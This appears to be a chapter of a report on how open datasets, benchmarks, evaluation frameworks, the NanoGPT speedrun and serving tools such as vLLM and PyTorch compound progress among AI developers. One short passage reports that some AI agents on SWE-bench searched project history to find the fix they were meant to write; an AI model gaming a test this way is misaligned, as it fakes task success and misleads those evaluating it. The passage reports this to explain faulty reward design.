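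Scoring all of FineWeb with Llama would have taken a great deal of compute, so the team trained a small classifier to predict Llama's scores. They trained it on 410,000 of the scored pages and checked it on another 50,000. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours. The team kept pages with a score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and released them as FineWeb-Edu.

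The gain was measured by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 33% to 37%. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%.

FineWeb-Edu's filter favours text that resembles school material, and the largest gains were on tests like school exams. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on such tests, while models trained on a dataset from the DataComp-LM project did better on questions about everyday situations. The SmolLM2 team combined 60% FineWeb-Edu with 40% of the DataComp-LM dataset and kept most of the benefits of both.

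Other teams have reused the procedure as well as the data:

- **Mathematics.** FineMath applies it to mathematical web pages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on both FineMath and FineWeb-Edu.
- **German.** *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a newer Llama to score 500,000 German pages. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models gave worse labels on average, so the quality of the labelling model does matter.

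This is compounding as defined earlier, since an open model improved an open dataset, which later developers used to train more open models. It is less clear how much this depended on Llama. Nvidia later relabelled the same 460,000 pages with two other open-weight models, so Hugging Face could probably have built the dataset without Llama, though not as easily without any open models. Penedo and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft had already used similar filters on their private data, so FineWeb-Edu mainly helped other developers catch up with the leading companies.

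### DataComp-LM and a fair comparison of datasets

Developers who publish a new dataset usually train a new model on it, with its own design and computing budget. If the model does well, it is hard to tell whether the data is the reason. Li and colleagues addressed this with a benchmark that keeps everything except the data the same. Participants choose text from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens, or add their own, then train a model with a standard recipe and run the same 53 tests on it.

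The experiments come in five sizes. The smallest uses a 412-million-parameter model and takes 26 GPU-hours, and the largest uses a 7-billion-parameter model and takes 7,300. Results at the smaller sizes predicted results at the larger sizes fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 across ten methods. A university group can therefore test an idea cheaply before anyone pays for a large run.

The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. A very simple classifier was the best way to select pages, ahead of the more expensive method of asking a language model whether each page was useful. The classifier worked best when trained to recognise text like popular explanations on Reddit and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by OpenAI's GPT-4. Keeping the top 10% of pages produced a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. A closed model's outputs therefore contributed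 to this dataset too.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU. MAP-Neo, previously the best model with open data, scored 6.6 points lower and used about 1.7 times as much computing as DCLM's model. Llama 3 8B scored 66% and used 6.6 times as much computing as DCLM's model. The comparison with Llama is flattering to DCLM's model, because Meta trained Llama well past the point where extra text brings large gains, and DCLM's model was weaker at code and mathematics. Under the fixed recipe, with 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

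Nvidia then combined the two projects' work. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, used DCLM's classifier together with two trained on the relabelled FineWeb-Edu pages, because each one missed many good pages. They also had an open-weight Mistral model rephrase documents, which added 1.9 trillion tokens. To compare datasets, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and changed only the web text:

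| Web dataset | Total tokens | Unique tokens from real pages | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

Models trained on the full Nemotron-CC score no better on MMLU than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, but Nemotron-CC has four times as much unique text. That matters in long training runs, because repeating the same text more than about four times brings little further benefit. Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. Less than half of Nvidia's training text came from Nemotron-CC. Nvidia's model beat Meta's by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 on average.

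Su and colleagues describe their aim as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then help produce better data. The table is good evidence that open datasets improved quickly and that models trained on them improved as a result. It is weaker evidence for the flywheel, because Nvidia changed several methods at once and did not test how much the better labelling models contributed.

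### Open training data in 2025 and 2026

Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3, draws heavily on earlier releases. Ettinger and colleagues reused text that the DataComp-LM team had already extracted, and followed that team's filtering closely. They took code and mathematical pages from Hugging Face's collections. Their scientific papers from arXiv came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama. This reuse saved work, but the arXiv papers stop at April 2023. Ai2's main addition was nearly a trillion tokens from academic PDFs.

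The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens from 24 sources. Newly created datasets supplied about 11% of the tokens, and recreations of other groups' published datasets supplied another 17%. The rest was existing data, some of it Ai2's own, that the team reused or lightly altered. The sources included two Nvidia collections.

Nvidia has become one of the largest suppliers of open training data. It released 2.5 trillion new tokens of web text with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It produced 2.1 trillion of these by using Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model, to rephrase pages that were good but not outstanding. It also used Qwen3 to translate pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, Nvidia noticed that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to translated adverts and small talk. It filtered these out before publishing the data, so later developers received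 slightly better data than Nvidia had used itself.

Post-training data now includes more than questions and answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) came with worked examples and automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning. Small projects also use such collections. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes experiments in which every model trained on 200,000 conversations from three Nemotron datasets.

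*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes the June 2026 release, reports measured gains from individual datasets. Nvidia used Qwen3 to write factual questions from Hugging Face's cleaned copy of Wikipedia. Adding them to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run raised a smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA fact test from 40.2% to 50.2%. A set of legal datasets, partly built from openly licensed court cases, raised the average on LegalBench from 64.6% to 74.7%. Some of that gain probably comes from training on tasks like those in the test, because several of the legal datasets closely match LegalBench tasks and one has the benchmark's name in its title.

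### How few examples can teach a model to reason?

Within weeks of R1's release, two small open datasets suggested that developers could teach reasoning with far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used for its distilled models. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning generated by a closed Google model, then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%.

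A similar Qwen model trained on the 817 examples in LIMO, another dataset from early 2025, scored 57.1%. An older Qwen model trained the same way scored only about 10%. This is probably because the newer model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long, careful answers. If so, small datasets make post-training cheap only for developers who already have a strong base model.

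Broader skills seem to need more data. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of reasoning problems, produced a model good enough for comparing recipes. Adding as many as 100,000 examples of following precise instructions then raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7% to 70.4%, but did not change performance in mathematics. The final dataset had about 2.25 million examples, including many different answers to the same questions.

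After this stage, further training Olmo 3 to imitate answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made it worse. The team improved the model by pairing each answer of the same kind with a poor one from a tiny Qwen model and training Olmo 3 to prefer the better answer. This raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 66.2% to 70.7%.

### Fewer popular models disclose their data

While a few groups have published more training data, most popular models now come without it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and just under 40% in 2025. Mozilla's 2026 survey of open releases suggests that the problem has continued, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

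These figures measure downloads, so they could fall even while the amount of open data grows. They also include image and speech models. Some of the decline probably reflects a move from small text classifiers, which often had documented data, to large generative models. Still, the decline weakens one route to compounding, since a company such as Alibaba can train on FineWeb without publishing the data it adds. The weights Alibaba releases do help other developers make data, as Nvidia did with Qwen3.

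Companies have commercial reasons for this, since they treat data selection as a trade secret. They also have legal ones.

### Copyright and restrictions on crawlers

Publishing a dataset lets copyright holders see what is in it. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and its host took it offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Keeping a dataset secret does not remove the legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' lawsuit over pirated books.

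The Pile's successor, the Common Pile, contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its makers used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, which performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. So developers can train a useful model without unlicensed text, but in mid-2025 its performance was still about two years behind. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* also describes the Common Corpus, a multilingual alternative with 2 trillion tokens, but notes that it may do less to exclude texts with wrongly stated licences.

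Website owners can also tell crawlers to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found that in about a year, the owners of sites in the C4 dataset had fully closed off at least 5% of its text to AI crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Older crawls remain available, but they go out of date.

These restrictions probably affect open datasets more than private ones. A large company can pay a publisher for access, but the contract is unlikely to let it republish the text. Ai2's crawler obeyed website restrictions and did not bypass paywalls, but still collected 238 million PDFs, so there is more usable text to find. Rephrasing old pages also helps, but it can't add information about events that happened after the pages were written.

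## What do shared benchmarks and evaluation code add?

Hugging Face knew that FineWeb-Edu was better than FineWeb because it had tested models trained on each. Developers depend on such comparisons for most of their choices, but two teams can ask the same model the same questions and get very different scores. This can happen because a list of questions doesn't specify how to word the prompt, how many worked examples to include, or how to decide which answer the model gave.

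In June 2023 Hugging Face ran the MMLU test using several groups' evaluation code. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.7% with Stanford's program and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. Falcon-40B, another open model, scored 57.1% and 52.7%, so which of the two ranked higher depended on the program. Stanford's program had the model write the letter of its answer, while EleutherAI's compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option. Both methods are reasonable, but there is little value in comparing a score from one with a score from the other.

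### Evaluation frameworks and leaderboards

An evaluation framework defines in code how each test is run. In EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a file for each test specifies the questions, the prompt, the number of worked examples and the scoring rule. The harness then loads a model, collects its answers or probabilities and computes the score. Developers don't have to write their own code for published tests, and they can rerun a rival's open model under the same settings. Connecting 50 models to 200 tests one pair at a time would take 10,000 pieces of code, but with a common format it takes 250, one for each model and one for each test.

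The harness has not made scores fully comparable. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), in which its developers review three years of work, still lists sensitivity to the set-up and poor reproducibility among the main problems. Much of the knowledge of how to run a test properly was unwritten, and the developers tried to record it.

*Inspect*, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is suited to tests in which a model uses tools, holds a long conversation or has its answers graded by another model. These tests take more engineering to build than multiple-choice ones. The institute made Inspect public in May 2024 and runs many of its own tests of frontier models on it, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The institute also supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model, open or closed.

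Leaderboards save developers the cost of running tests themselves. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ran the EleutherAI harness on its own GPUs for open models submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard, so a small team could compare its model's score with others for free. Chatbot Arena supplies human raters, so developers don't have to recruit them. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

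### Turning a test into training material

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a program that scores each attempt. A benchmark with automatic scoring already has both. A developer can turn it into a training environment by adding a workspace that resets after every attempt and using the score as the reward. Training also requires many more tasks than testing does, and the developer has to keep the training tasks separate from the test questions.

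For example, SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led team released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the project's code from just before a programmer fixed the bug. The model edits the code, and the scoring program runs the project's own tests. The task counts as solved if the tests that failed before the real fix now pass and those that passed before still do. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the tasks.

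Other researchers then used the same recipe to make training tasks in the benchmark's format. SWE-Gym, from December 2024, has 2,438 tasks from 11 projects, and R2E-Gym, from 2025, has about 8,100. In July 2025 a team from the Agentica project and the company Together AI trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, using a variant of GRPO that included some of DAPO's changes. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, rose from 23% to 42%. Training took six days on 64 GPUs, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The work is an example of compounding as defined earlier, because the team got the base model, the algorithm and the tasks from other groups' releases and then published its own model, data and code.

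A faulty scoring program does more harm in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. In September 2025, researchers noticed that some agents working on SWE-bench searched the project's history and found the fix they were supposed to write. If a training environment had the same loophole, the model would learn to look for the fix there.

Several organisations now share environments in common formats. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training tools, opened its Environments Hub in August 2025. That November it released INTELLECT-3, which it had trained from a Z.ai base model using environments from the Hub. Meta and Hugging Face launched a similar project, OpenEnv, in October 2025, and Nvidia released scored tasks with Nemotron 3 Super in 2026. These collections help followers most if Lambert is right that post-training now depends more on a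 model's own attempts than on a teacher model's answers.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can rarely measure how much one open contribution adds to another. The NanoGPT speedrun is an exception, because the task stays fixed while contributors improve the method in public. The task is to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on unseen FineWeb text falls to 3.28 (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At 3.28, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 4% (*e*^−3.28).

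The starting point was a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. Contributors may change almost anything except the text. Because results vary between runs, contributors must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance that luck explains it. Each record comes with its code, which the next contributor builds on.

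By January 2025 the time was below three minutes, and training used only 0.73 billion tokens. The time later fell to 39.9 seconds, and on 28 October 2026 *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced 6.7 seconds. The table shows some of the larger steps.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up from this step | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43× | 1.4× |
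| Muon training method | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26× | 1.8× |
| New activation function, normalisation and starting weights | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47× | 3.0× |
| Longer inputs with a faster attention library | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.43× | 8.9× |
| Smaller attention heads, more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 s | 67.8 s | 1.09× | 40× |
| Cheaper output calculation, larger lookup table and other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69× | 68× |
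| Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95× | 403× |

The gains multiply because each change shortens a run that earlier changes have already made faster. Between January 2025 and the 67.6-second record, more than seventy records cut the time by only about 1.5% each on average, but together they made training 3.2 times as fast. Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again, and many of the new improvements had so far appeared only in the speedrun's own code.

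Most of the early gains came from other people's research. By March 2026, when the total speed-up was about 31-fold, techniques copied directly from papers and software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun for 1.6. Original changes took roughly eight times as much work per 1% of speed-up as copied ones, though that figure relies on an AI model's guesses at the hours behind each change. If it is roughly right, published research saved the contributors a lot of work.

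The later records allow a rare estimate of *p*, the exponent that measures how much earlier work helps. Two prolific contributors spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or around 14 hours per 1%. That rate seems to have stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. If *A* is training speed, a constant number of hours per percentage gain implies that *p* is close to 1. If *A* is the number of improvements found, *p* is close to zero, because the next improvement took as long to find as the last one. So past work increased the absolute gain in speed from each new idea without making ideas easier to find. The estimate covers only one doubling of speed, and the hours are rough.

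### Which improvements work on larger models?

The best evidence of a speedrun method working at scale is for Muon. In each training step, the software calculates a change *G* to each weight matrix. This change combines many separate directions, and usually a few of them are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal:

$$G = USV^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

The matrix *S* contains the strengths, and *U* and *V* contain the directions. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. According to Jordan, Muon needed about a third less training text than the usual method in the speedrun and added less than 2% to the running time. Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on small images, and took the fast approximation from a draft paper by Bernstein and Newhouse.

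Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, as *Aster* (2026) notes. K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. The small test showed that Muon was promising but did not reveal the instability that Moonshot had to fix.

The evidence for the rest of the recipe comes only from much smaller models. Jordan's group scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233. Karpathy's own program had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same recipe was already about 3.5 times as fast as the original. Karpathy has since added many speedrun improvements to a separate project, nanochat, which matches that GPT-2 model on a set of 22 tests for about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training the GPT-2 model cost about $43,000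 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of ten of the difference.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also compared the two sizes and found similar gains, slightly larger in the small model. It estimates an improvement of about 1.6-fold per year since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and suggests that some changes work only at one size. Jordan thinks methods that impose extra structure on the model, such as a cap on its output values, are unlikely to scale.

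The 6.7-second record is harder to interpret. Brunborg's program builds a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, showing which tokens most often follow each short sequence, and gives the model the most common ones as hints. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in that training text. On such passages the hints cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases, but in both cases the program looks up text that the model has not learned. The technique may be useful, but it accounts for a factor of six in the total and is of little help in understanding how to train a large model faster.

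### AI agents and the public record

Researchers have also turned the speedrun into a task for AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether they can reproduce each record, starting from the previous one. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) scores runs by total running time, stops any run after 1,500 seconds and forbids changes to how the program measures loss.

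AI agents have so far been much better at combining public ideas than at finding new ones. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. Both needed new human records to keep improving, and neither could beat the baseline when the researchers required original ideas.

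Later models did better with less help. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents had no internet access and started from a method that took 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the agents may have learned many of the ideas from public code and papers during training. If agents make it easy to test every published idea in combination with every other, each open contribution becomes more useful to later developers.

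### Test questions in the training data

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and into training data. Developers try to remove them by searching for long matching phrases, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They wanted to measure contamination, which is how much models' scores rise because they have trained on a benchmark's questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions tended to have larger drops. So contamination raised some scores, but it explained only a small part of most of them.

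Coding tests can also be contaminated, because the original fixes are in public repositories that models may train on. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after finding that leading models could recall the original fixes for some of the tasks, and that many of the tasks its models still failed had faulty tests. Private benchmarks reduce the risk of contamination, which is one reason they can show a different gap between open and closed models.

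### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also raise its ranking without using the test questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest of ten random scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points. A 100-point lead on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

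The researchers also tested this on the real site and found that submitting several versions of a model could raise a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical. The Arena also showed open models to voters less often than closed models and removed more of them, so developers of open models received less data about what voters liked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards mainly measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users.

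The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private tests was public, that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that they published scores only for released versions. They also disputed the paper's count of open models. Their reply partly answers the charge of secrecy, but a company that can afford to build and test 27 versions still has an advantage. The rule about released versions had also just failed. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, while the publicly downloadable weights later ranked 32nd. New votes will correct a lucky score over time, but not the advantage of a style tuned to please voters.

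### When a test stops telling models apart

Popular benchmarks also become less useful over time. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024 because the best models' scores had bunched together near the top. It closed the leaderboard the next year, partly out of concern that people were still optimising for tests that no longer mattered.

Speedruns can reach a similar limit. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) applied the format to models that work with databases, and the record run was soon eight times as fast as the original program. The model now passes the target by a wide margin at the first check, which takes 60% of the measured time. Contributors could therefore set a new record by speeding up the check without improving the training.

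### Do shared tests improve models or only their scores?

Older work on image recognition gives some reason for optimism that gains on a public benchmark reflect real progress. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, which researchers had used for years. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and gains on the old test came with gains at least as large on the new one.

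*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that newer base language models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the apparent progress at a given level of computing came from practice on the type of question in the test. Such practice is not cheating, and it helps users who want that kind of question answered, but the gain is narrower than a general improvement in ability.

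The same concern applies to coding environments modelled on SWE-bench. An agent that fixes more bugs in unfamiliar Python projects has learned something useful, but its score may overstate how well it would handle other programming work. The speedrun provides better evidence of real progress, at least before the lookup-table record, because a method such as Muon also worked on very different models. Shared tests therefore speed up work on whatever they measure. Followers gain the most because they get a target, a score and training tasks without having to design them. The tests could also help the leading laboratories, which can use Muon as freely as Moonshot did, but those laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they have benefited.

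## What do open training and serving tools add?

The NanoGPT speedrun contributors built their training software on PyTorch, a free library that Meta developed and most AI researchers use. Developers also share serving software, which runs finished models and largely determines how much an open model costs to use and how soon people can use it.

### The software between a model file and a working service

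PyTorch supplies the basic operations of a neural network. The developer writes the calculation that turns an input into a prediction, and PyTorch works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It can also run the same program on different kinds of chip. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that almost 70% of machine learning papers with published code use PyTorch, and it lists OpenAI among the companies that use it. This is unusually clear evidence that a leading closed developer relies on open work, though OpenAI could have used Google's rival library, TensorFlow.

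Hugging Face's Transformers library contains ready-made code for many published model designs, so a developer can load a model in a few lines.

FlashAttention speeds up the attention calculation on GPUs. For an input of 8,000 tokens, each attention head computes up to 64 million scores. Moving these to and from the GPU's main memory can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention does the calculation in small pieces that fit in the chip's faster memory and keeps running totals, so it never writes the full table of scores to main memory.

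Larger models need software that divides the work. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 gigabytes of memory, far more than one GPU holds. Libraries such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Nvidia's Megatron-LM spread this data over many GPUs and manage the communication between them.

A serving engine runs the finished model for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are the main open engines for data centres, while llama.cpp mostly runs quantised models on laptops and other small machines.

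Serving engines also help to train models, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers. Libraries such as verl and slime use a serving engine to generate the answers, then update the model's weights and load them back into the engine. In June 2026, vLLM announced vime, which connects slime's training code to vLLM. A faster engine therefore makes it cheaper to develop the next model as well as to run the current one.

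### How vLLM fits more users on a GPU

The numbers that a serving engine stores for every earlier token make up the key-value cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the example of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each token needs two sets of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at 2 bytes per number:

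$$2 \times 5{,}120 \times 40 \times 2 \approx 800\ \text{kilobytes}$$

On a 40-gigabyte GPU, the weights take up 26 gigabytes and leave about 12 for the cache, which is enough for 15,700 tokens.

Earlier engines stored each request's cache in one continuous stretch of memory. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, they reserved space for the longest one possible. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, only seven requests fit in memory. If each request used 500 tokens, about three quarters of the reserved space would be empty. Kwon and colleagues found that the systems they tested used only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory for actual token data.

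vLLM uses a method called PagedAttention, which manages the cache the way an operating system manages a computer's memory. It divides the cache into blocks, by default of 16 tokens each, and gives a request another block only when the last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, because vLLM keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. A 500-token request takes 32 blocks, with space for 512 tokens, so about 30 such requests fit instead of seven.

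A bigger batch matters because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory at every step, whether it is producing one token or thirty. Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM had two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems at similar response times. Orca, one of those systems, was not public, so they built their own version. Even when they gave that version the exact length of every answer in advance, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests per second on a set of real ChatGPT conversations. The attention step became 20–26% slower because the software had to look up scattered blocks. vLLM's throughput gain was smaller for a large model with plenty of spare memory and short requests.

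Blocks also let answers share memory. When a model writes several answers to one question, as GRPO requires, vLLM can store the question once and copy a block only when the answers start to differ.

Serving engines have improved greatly since 2023. For DeepSeek's large models, the vLLM project reports 2,200 output tokens per second on each Nvidia H200 GPU. Engineers from Meta and Nvidia, writing for vLLM, later reached 10,100 on the newer GB200. Much of the difference presumably comes from the better chip, and the two tests used different set-ups.

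Those figures combine the output for many users, so they don't show how fast one user gets an answer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GPUs. Adding a small draft model raised the speed to 370. The draft model guesses the next several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than generating them one at a time. K3 still uses paged blocks for its MLA layers, but its Kimi Delta Attention layers keep a fixed-size summary, so they needed a different kind of cache.

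### Running a new model on its first day

A shared engine saves work when a new model resembles an old one. Since April 2025, vLLM has been able to run models using the Transformers library's code. Google's VaultGemma, for example, became available in vLLM this way, so nobody had to write a separate version for the engine. A laboratory that copies DeepSeek's design can also reuse much of the serving software that others wrote for DeepSeek.

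Kimi K3 was much harder to support because its design broke many assumptions in existing engines. Moonshot shared the architecture before release and contributed caching code to vLLM. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD and several hosting companies also helped. As a result, vLLM could run the model on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that SGLang could also run K3 that day, and that the Miles library supported reinforcement learning on it.

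Companies outside this group benefited too. Umans, a small hosting company, had neither early access nor an agreement with Moonshot. Its *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company still served the model on launch day, using the public weights and the new versions of the two engines.

Some of the work on K3 then helped with other models, since the new cache works for any model that mixes the same two kinds of layer. One of the cache's rules for deciding what to keep came from vLLM's earlier support for DeepSeek V4. In November, vLLM supported Kimi K3.1 Pro on its first day as well.

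K3's attention code improved in a similar way. Moonshot released a fast program for its new attention layers, and the vLLM team adapted it to more GPUs. An independent developer, Shikhar Mishra, then made it faster on the H100. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested his changes on newer chips and added them to vLLM. This is compounding as defined earlier, because each contributor built on the previous one's published code. The time saved is harder to estimate, because Moonshot could have released its own engine with K3, as developers sometimes do.

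### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

Shared tools need maintainers, but a company may hesitate to improve software that a competitor controls. In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. PyTorch had long been free to use and modify, so the transfer mainly changed who governed the project.

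Yue and Nagle used this to study how control affects contributions. They collected the public record of code changes from April 2020 to September 2023, worked out where contributors worked, and compared company employees with contributors with no known company affiliation.

The paper's estimates imply that the share of outside companies' contributors who were active in a given month rose from about 11% to 15%. That is an increase of about 35%, though the paper reports roughly 25% because it divides the change by the later level instead of the earlier one. The increase was statistically significant in the six months before the announcement, when some companies already knew of the plan, but not in the year after it.

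Chip makers accounted for the increase. The share of their contributors who were active in a given month roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. (The paper reports this as a 47% increase, again using the later level as its base.) Application developers and cloud companies did not contribute more.

Yue and Nagle attribute the difference between chip makers and application developers to what each stood to lose. A chip maker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own chips, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for those chips. An application developer relies on PyTorch's ordinary commands, which Meta was unlikely to change. Nvidia was the only major chip maker that did not increase its contributions, and it had already been contributing for years.

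ChatGPT came out two months after the transfer and greatly increased demand for AI chips, which could also explain the result. To check this, the researchers looked at TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers did not increase their contributions there relative to other companies, so the chip boom alone probably doesn't explain the result at PyTorch.

Overall, PyTorch gained only slightly. Meta promised continued investment in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), but participation by Meta employees fell sharply after a temporary rise, which offset much of the gain from outside contributors. The study counts activity rather than the value of the code. Still, support for more kinds of chip should give later developers more choice of hardware. The PyTorch Foundation says it now also hosts vLLM and DeepSpeed.

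### How fast is the price of AI falling?

Anyone can download an open model and vLLM and start selling access to the model, so hosts of the same model compete mainly on price and speed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how prices changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price of those tokens, then fitted

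$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

The logit rescales percentage scores, and *t* is time in years. The important number is β₂, which measures how the price of reaching a given score changes each year. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.6 means the price falls to a fifth of its previous level each year.

Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. A test run that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later. Prices fell slightly more slowly for open models than for closed ones, perhaps because companies hosting open models already had thin profit margins, while closed developers had room to cut theirs.

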